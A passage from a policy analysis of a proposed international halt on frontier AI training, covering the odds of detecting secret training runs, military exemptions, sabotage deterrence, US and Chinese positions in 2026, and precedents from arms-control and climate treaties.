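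*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring a rival's data centres, relies on the same principle, which it takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A cheat who wants to stay hidden fails the first time anything goes wrong, so modest checks add up. If a secret project runs a 5 per cent risk of exposure each month, its total risk passes 25 per cent in the sixth month. At the same rate, a 12-day training run would face a risk of only about 2 per cent.

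The detection rate that a halt needs depends heavily on the stakes:

| Case | Gain if missed | Penalty if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 30 | Over 25% |
| Mild penalty | 10 | 5 | Over 67% |
| Very large gain | 300 | 30 | Over 91% |
| Lawful training at an exempt site | 10 | 0 | Over 100%, which is impossible |

The penalty for breaking a halt could well be mild. Finke assumes that great powers would obey mainly to protect their reputations, which he says matter most if states with and without advanced AI keep trading with each other. That is uncertain. The gain from cheating could also be enormous, because a government might expect the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else. Even inspection as good as that used for nuclear material might not deter cheating then. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025),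 the standard for nuclear safeguards is about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of that material.

A state caught cheating would also lose its rival's restraint. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a detailed plan for an American-Chinese slowdown, estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of winning, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. One reader objected that China would win anyway, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by signing the deal, and would risk losing it by cheating.

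Detection deters only if other governments accept the evidence. Suppose monitors would notice a secret run 40 per cent of the time, but the host could pass off half of those cases as faulty equipment. The effective chance of detection would be 20 per cent, too low to deter a secret run in the first example. The working draft also warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation.

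Under a halt that covers only commercial training, a ministry could train a model without breaking the treaty. Even if a rival had proof of the whole training run, the treaty would impose no penalty. Rivals might respond by training their own models, which is the race the halt was meant to stop. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat picks the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Better inspections of companies would therefore not help, because a government could use the exemption without risking a penalty.

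A comprehensive halt restores the penalty, although the chance of detection may still be too low. A halt that permits some state uses also penalizes work outside the permitted list, but the ministry in the earlier example could reduce its risk by calling a general model a radar model. If inspectors objected, it could claim an honest disagreement about the rules.

### What a clean inspection proves

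Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a site is doing secret training. It sends inspectors who would catch such training 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, and they find nothing. Out of 100 such sites, 20 would be doing secret training and the inspectors would catch 16. That leaves 4 sites with undetected training among the 84 with clean reports, so the rival's estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. A second clean inspection would lower it to about 1 per cent, provided it was just as likely to catch training that the first had missed.

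If the site is exempt, no inspectors come and the rival's estimate stays at 20 per cent. Inspecting nearby companies makes little difference. If the 20 per cent consists of a 5 per cent chance that a company is training and a 15 per cent chance that the army is, a clean inspection of the companies lowers the total only to about 17 per cent, almost all of it suspicion of the army.

Permitted training also weakens the evidence from sensors. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a base is training a forbidden general model. If nine in ten honest ministries are training permitted radar models, detecting training at the base would raise the rival's estimate only to about 22 per cent. A halt that permits some training is therefore believable only if hosts also let inspectors review the code and data.

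### Planning for the worst

Defence ministries may not relax even if the chance of being surprised by a rival's secret model is only 5 per cent. Suppose a country would lose 100 units from such a surprise and 3 from keeping its own training program ready. The program is then worth keeping whenever the chance of a surprise is above 3 per cent. The country's defence ministry would close the program only after two clean inspections.

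Without good evidence, such caution can produce large errors. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Meanwhile, the United States had expanded its own missile program.

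Fear of a rival's surprise breakthrough can also lead to an attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for better information or strike first, and it knows the rival faces the same choice. Under a commercial-only halt, the military's exempt computers would always give rivals a reason for such suspicion.

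An exemption would also make the halt less convincing to the companies it binds. If the Pentagon kept training AI, American executives and Beijing could both reasonably conclude that the US government did not think training was dangerous in itself. The companies would then have good reason to keep their engineers and machines ready, or to seek work in the exempt sector. An engineer might see little point in reporting her employer for a training run that the army could lawfully do.

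### How long would a breakout take?

American officials said the 2015 nuclear deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to make enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. That would give other countries more time to notice and respond. A training halt likewise needs a breakout time longer than rivals need to detect a violation and act on it.

A halt that left chips in service would make this difficult. A state with a million H100-equivalents running permitted inference could switch them to training and, at the faster rate used earlier, perform 10^26 FLOP in about 28 hours. Preparing data and code and assembling a team would take longer than the computing. Under a comprehensive halt, those preparations might take weeks or months, especially if the engineers had moved to other jobs. A ministry with a quota for defensive training would already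 have a practised team, so it could break out faster.

Under a halt that binds only companies, an army can lawfully train past the limit, so rivals would have no agreed point at which to respond. This could frighten them more than a short breakout time would.

Growing stocks of chips can make this worse. In *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence until 2040. They hold back research into better algorithms but let computing capacity grow. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because states could quickly turn them to AI research if the deal broke down.

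Under the plan described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy the other's new chips if the deal failed, using remote kill switches or by attacking data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack would not hit either power's home territory. Armies would be very reluctant to put their own chips in those countries. But if the plan exempted military chips, each side would keep a reserve that its rival could not destroy.

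A state can also resume training lawfully by withdrawing from the agreement. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, compared with 12 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. He considers a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction began could resume training before the outsider caught up. A short notice period would also give rivals less time to respond to a member leaving in bad faith.

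MIRI warns that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before others stop it. If the others aren't sure they can stop it, they may abandon the halt and join the race, and the whole agreement could collapse.

### Do spies already give enough warning?

Intelligence agencies watch military sites whether or not a treaty lets inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, because spying is their job. The missile estimates of 1961 support this argument, since they were made without inspectors in the Soviet Union. If a rival sees a 20 per cent chance of secret training at an exempt base, and its spies would detect such training 80 per cent of the time but find nothing, its estimate should also fall to about 5 per cent.

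Good intelligence can supply the evidence that inspections would have provided, but exempt training would still carry no penalty if spies discovered it, because it would be lawful. Spies may also be unable to show their evidence to other governments without exposing its source.

The evidence on how well spies could track a rival's AI progress is mixed. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to an article that Arnold quotes. But the release was a poor test of secrecy, because DeepSeek had openly published the model underlying R1 a month earlier. Agencies would presumably pay closer attention during a halt. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* nonetheless doubts that great powers would see each other's progress clearly enough to recognise the critical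 threshold in advance.

A secret project could still be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot confidently rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one would be difficult. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before a deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US government unambiguous evidence. With a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, that would be 40,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents, and the larger number could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The group's members had different intuitions about these estimates and say they remain very uncertain.

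*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence easy to collect but also spread so much noise and disinformation that human sources would become more important. Recruiting a source inside a secret military laboratory is slow, and a halt that began after a trigger might leave little time for it.

### Could threats of sabotage replace inspection?

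In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a moratorium would work by itself, because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit and each side would fear the other's secret work. They propose relying on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

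The threat of sabotage is attractive under a halt with exemptions because it would penalise training that the treaty allows. A saboteur can attack an army's data centre as well as a company's. Sabotage may also be feasible, since a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI found that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centres for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

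Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged. In the model, a cheat that loses only its secret program ends up where it would have been if it had obeyed, so the penalty is close to zero. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something else it values, such as its lawful data centres or its power grid, which would raise the risk of war. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection but argue that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its program and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

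MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether sabotage can stop a program. Developers who discover interference in a training run can return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described in the essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. The author admits that the sample is small.

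States also need evidence to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of an attack to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing that line at fully automated AI research, which MIRI considers dangerously late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter rivals. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

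That reply works better for a conspicuous program than for a hidden one. A rival cannot sabotage a data centre it has not found, and a mistaken attack does far more harm than a mistaken request for an inspection. Better security could also make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone.

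Sabotage is more plausible as a last resort to back up a halt than as a substitute for including militaries in it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a robust way to "detect and deny violations". They also say that the more stable forms of their scheme include verification.

### A narrow halt that inspectors can check

A government might reasonably prefer a narrow halt that it can verify to a comprehensive one that it can't. Suppose a comprehensive halt gave inspectors only a 10 per cent chance of detecting secret training on military bases, and a rival put the chance of such training at 20 per cent. A clean report would lower that estimate to about 18 per cent, hardly better than if military bases were exempt. The penalty for cheating would have to exceed nine times the gain to deter it. Honest states would give up their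 military programs and still not trust each other.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) gives this view some support. It finds workable ways to verify some international rules on AI but warns that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. A halt that covered the software in every drone would probably lose credibility because nobody could check parts of it.

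The objection is strong against a long list of prohibited military uses, but much weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips whether a military or a company conducts them. Drafters can make a halt narrower by raising the limit instead of exempting governments and militaries. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100 times as many chips as a run of 10^24 FLOP to finish in the same time, which makes it much harder to hide. A halt that bound everyone above 10^26 FLOP would therefore be easier to believe than a commercial-only halt at 10^24. However, it would let every state openly train models with up to 100 times as much computation as Scher and colleagues would allow.

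## Which version of a halt would states join?

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to halt AI training by its companies or armed forces. Their statements that autumn give some idea of the terms each might accept if it changed its mind.

### Washington's position

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international efforts to regulate AI. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he has often called a hoax, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, made the remark about "unilateral disarmament" the next day, hours before Xi was due to arrive for a summit. Taken literally, Stanley's objection doesn't apply to a halt that also binds China's army. But he told the same audience that the United States had to maintain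 its dominance in AI, MeriTalk reported. Even a perfectly mutual halt would stop the country from extending its lead.

After the summit, Trump said that lead was at least a year and perhaps two, and that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke and ChinaTalk put it at six or seven months. A government that thinks it is further ahead expects to lose more by stopping.

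Trump sounded milder in November. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and Hegseth had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. These statements make it unlikely that the administration was preparing to limit the Pentagon's AI.

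A later government might think differently. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi, and the Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections. But a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so many Republicans would have to support it whoever was president.

### Beijing's position

China is friendlier to international AI institutions. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules and might have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. He has not proposed that this or any other body limit training.

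In 2018, Chinese diplomats told UN talks on autonomous weapons that China would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they did not extend that support to a ban on developing them. They also defined such weapons very narrowly, as systems that nobody could stop once they had started. A training halt would restrict development, which China's offer did not cover.

Beijing also dislikes agreements that would lock in a disadvantage. It has consistently refused three-way nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Chinese trade economist Cui Fan said Washington seemed to want to manage AI's risks jointly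 with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Global Times is state-run, so his comment is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what it would accept in private.

The nuclear test ban suggests that China can accept a freeze while it is behind. When it signed the comprehensive ban in September 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. China had asked for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions but dropped the request during the talks. It carried out its last test two months before signing. Letting China stop training later than the United States might work the same way, though China has still not ratified the test ban.

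### The pledge in Spain

In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, both governments declined to sign a far weaker document, a pledge of 20 principles with no legal force. Asia Financial reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and Ukraine. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

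The United States and about 60 other countries had endorsed a modest blueprint at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. This time some delegations hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal commitment. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

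A text that left armed forces almost entirely free failed to attract the two countries that matter most. This may be partly because it offered them nothing in return, since no signatory could count on a rival changing its behaviour.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The dialogue and incident channel announced in September are still mostly plans. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and neither government has defined which incidents it covers or what each must tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests could help identify a trigger for a halt, but Bessent did not suggest that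 either country would have to act if a model failed.

The November understanding on military decisions rests on Bessent's account, which he gave to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. These are quite different rules, and under the last one a general could launch an operation and leave AI to choose every target in it.

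Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. Biden got a firmer statement in November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

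Nobody has explained how either country would check compliance with the 2026 understanding, or what counts as human involvement. An army could train a model of any size and still comply by having an officer approve its recommendations. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips.

Even so, both understandings apply to armed forces and not to companies, the reverse of a commercial-only halt. Governments will evidently accept some limits on their militaries when those limits require little sacrifice, since few generals want to hand over nuclear launch decisions to AI anyway. Amodei similarly suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements, such as a global ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Armies would also lose little under that ban, because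 such weapons are already illegal, but they would lose much more by giving up the next frontier model.

### Do military exemptions win signatures?

People who favour exempting armed forces usually argue that great powers won't join otherwise. Two treaties from 1997 are the obvious tests of this claim, because the United States asked for military exceptions in both but got them in only one.

In September of that year, governments met in Oslo to finish a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The American delegation wanted an exception for mines in Korea and permission to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. It also wanted a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw if the country or an ally came under attack. The conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so Washington had no veto, and the other governments refused its demands. President Clinton announced that the United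 States would not sign. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty, and membership later passed 160. Russia, China, India and Israel also stayed out.

The ban does have a small protective exception of its own, which lets members keep a few mines for training people to find and clear them. But the other governments refused an exception for fighting.

The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, held up well until its members in eastern Europe felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left. Each borders Russia, which never joined. Under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country leaving is at war, so Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending its obligations instead. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. An exemption for border defence might have kept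 the five in the treaty, but it would have let them lay the mines the treaty bans.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, even though it obtained the exclusions its armed forces wanted at the climate talks in December 1997. Countries would not count emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping in their national totals, or emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. The chief American negotiator told the Senate a few months later that his team had achieved everything the Pentagon considered necessary. Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

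The exclusions failed to win ratification because they didn't address the Senate's objections. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that bound the United States without binding developing countries such as China, or that would seriously harm the American economy. A training halt could fail in the same way if senators worried mainly about the cost to American companies or about Chinese cheating, since exempting the Pentagon would not persuade them.

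The table adds some other agreements that this question touches.

| Agreement | Room left for armed forces | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Small amounts of the most dangerous agents, for protection | Member | Member |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban (1996) | None for test explosions | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| Landmine ban (1997) | A few mines for clearance training | Never signed | Never signed |
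| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | International fuel and UN-authorised operations | Signed, not ratified | Ratified, with no emissions target |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | National defence excluded | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
| Pledge in Spain (2026) | Almost complete, since it is not binding | Declined | Declined |

Whether states join a treaty seems to depend more on the military value of what it takes away than on how much it exempts their armed forces. Both great powers signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban, even though both treaties bind armed forces directly. The United States, which stayed out of the mine ban, thought it needed mines in Korea but had little use for nerve gas.

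The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty doesn't always need a military exemption to get states to join, and Kyoto shows that an exemption isn't always enough. We can't tell from these cases whether the United States would have signed the landmine ban if its demands had been met in Oslo. The table also covers only a handful of treaties on very different subjects, so it can't be used to estimate a probability.

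The landmine ban is also a poor guide because it did a lot of good without the great powers, whereas a training halt without them would do much less. A country that clears its own fields protects its own farmers whatever America does. But on Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China together have received about 82 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so a halt joined by every country except those two would cover less than a fifth of it.

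### An exemption covers the rival too

A government that asks for a military exemption normally has to grant the same exemption to every other state. Whether the exemption makes the halt more attractive to that government therefore depends on how much it would gain if its rival's army stopped training AI.

Suppose a government values a complete stop to the rival's military training at 12. Stopping its own military training would cost it 6, and letting inspectors onto its bases would cost another 2. If b is its confidence that the rival would really stop, binding both armies is worth:

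12b − 8

A government should prefer a halt that covers armies if b, its trust in the inspections, is above two-thirds, and a halt that exempts them if b is lower. Better verification could therefore persuade governments to sign a comprehensive halt, while an exemption mainly attracts governments that expect the inspections to fail.

These illustrative numbers would differ from country to country. A government that believes it is far ahead might value the rival's restraint at only 6. The result, 6b − 8, is negative even if b is 1, so no inspection regime would persuade it. The Trump administration talked roughly this way in 2026. But a government that feared losing control of its own army's models would lose less by stopping. If that loss fell from 6 to 1, the government would prefer to bind both armies whenever b was above a quarter.

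### The complaint about fairness

An exemption for government programs would formally be open to every state, but only a few have the chips and engineers to use it. A country with no military program would halt its companies' training and get nothing from the exemption. Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement has the same defect, since only a country that can build or buy a nuclear submarine can use it.

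India has long objected that nuclear treaties favour countries that already have the weapons. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose rules favour the five recognised nuclear powers. It also refused to sign the test ban in 1996, objecting that countries with plenty of test data could go on improving their weapons in the laboratory and that the treaty set no date for disarmament. India carried out its own tests two years later. A halt that froze existing military models or exempted existing military programs would invite the same objection, and states without them might likewise refuse to join and develop their own.

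Smaller countries have reason to be wary of deals between great powers. When a journalist asked whether regular three-way talks between China, Russia and the United States would leave other countries out, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China regards all countries, "big or small", as equal (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). That principle is hard to reconcile with a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would at first give vetoes only to China and the United States.

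States sometimes join unfair treaties. About 190 have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it promises them help with civilian nuclear power and partly because they didn't want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons. A halt agreement could similarly offer access to existing AI models and to chips for hospitals or research. The offer would be less attractive if suppliers could withdraw that access at will.

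### Russia, India, Israel, the Gulf and Europe

**Russia** trains nothing close to the frontier, so it would give up little in a halt that would hold back two stronger powers. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and a country that expects to lose that race should be glad to see it stopped. Moscow might well sign a comprehensive halt, but inspection would be difficult, and other states would have trouble believing that Russia was complying. Russia agreed to visits to its military biological laboratories but kept them shut, and Putin said of the three-power declaration in November that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

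**India** would probably reject a commercial-only halt and any list of permitted uses that favoured the countries already ahead. It might consider a comprehensive halt with equal rules for everyone, but its record on military AI isn't encouraging. In November 2023, a UN committee voted 164 to 5 to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, with India and Russia among the five against.

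**Israel** abstained in that vote, as did China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has signed the Chemical Weapons Convention without ratifying it. Given that record, it is unlikely to welcome inspectors into its military data centres, and would want an exemption or at least very light checks. American pressure could affect Israel's decision more than the wording of the halt, because Israel buys most of its advanced chips from American companies.

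**The Gulf states** depend on American chips too. Abu Dhabi's government trained Falcon 180B through its own research institute, so a halt that exempted state programs might let the emirate's main developer continue. Washington could prevent that by refusing to sell Abu Dhabi chips. Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, Gulf rulers will have less to give up in a halt, but also less reason to trust an American promise of access.

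**Europe's middle powers** signed the pledge in Spain, but their positions differ. France wanted defence kept out of European AI law, and its armed forces have an agreement with Mistral, the leading French developer. Countries without their own developer have less to protect. The landmine withdrawals suggest that the countries nearest Russia might join a comprehensive halt, then leave within a few years if Russian forces began to field something these countries could not match.

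### How each version looks to those who must sign

Even a commercial-only halt is unattractive to the United States under Trump. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, and this version would stop those laboratories from training new models. The exemption would also help the Pentagon less than it appears to, because its suppliers of frontier models would have to stop training. A comprehensive halt would be even less attractive. If a president came to want a halt, the most plausible version would keep existing models in service, allow narrow models, and give American inspectors access to Chinese sites.

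China has reason to distrust a commercial-only halt, since the American government has more chips at its disposal and a large pool of contractors to run them. Washington would worry that Beijing could order a company to work for the army. A comprehensive halt would limit the Pentagon, which China can't do by other means. In return, Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors and accept second place, at least for a time. It would probably ask for time to catch up, as it did in 1996, or for relief from chip controls. It could accept a halt that permitted certain state uses more easily than a ban with no exceptions, provided the list of permitted uses did not simply describe what American forces already had.

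Most other countries train no frontier models, so they would give up little by signing a comprehensive halt if both great powers joined and existing models stayed available. They have much less reason to sign a commercial-only halt, which would stop any companies they have from training while the American and Chinese militaries continued. A state that hosts American or Chinese data centres might still sign either version to stay on good terms with its supplier.

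All of these positions date from before any trigger had occurred. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes would keep costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". A disaster that frightened both governments could make a comprehensive halt acceptable within weeks. It could also convince each that it had to get the next model first, especially if the disaster looked like an attack.
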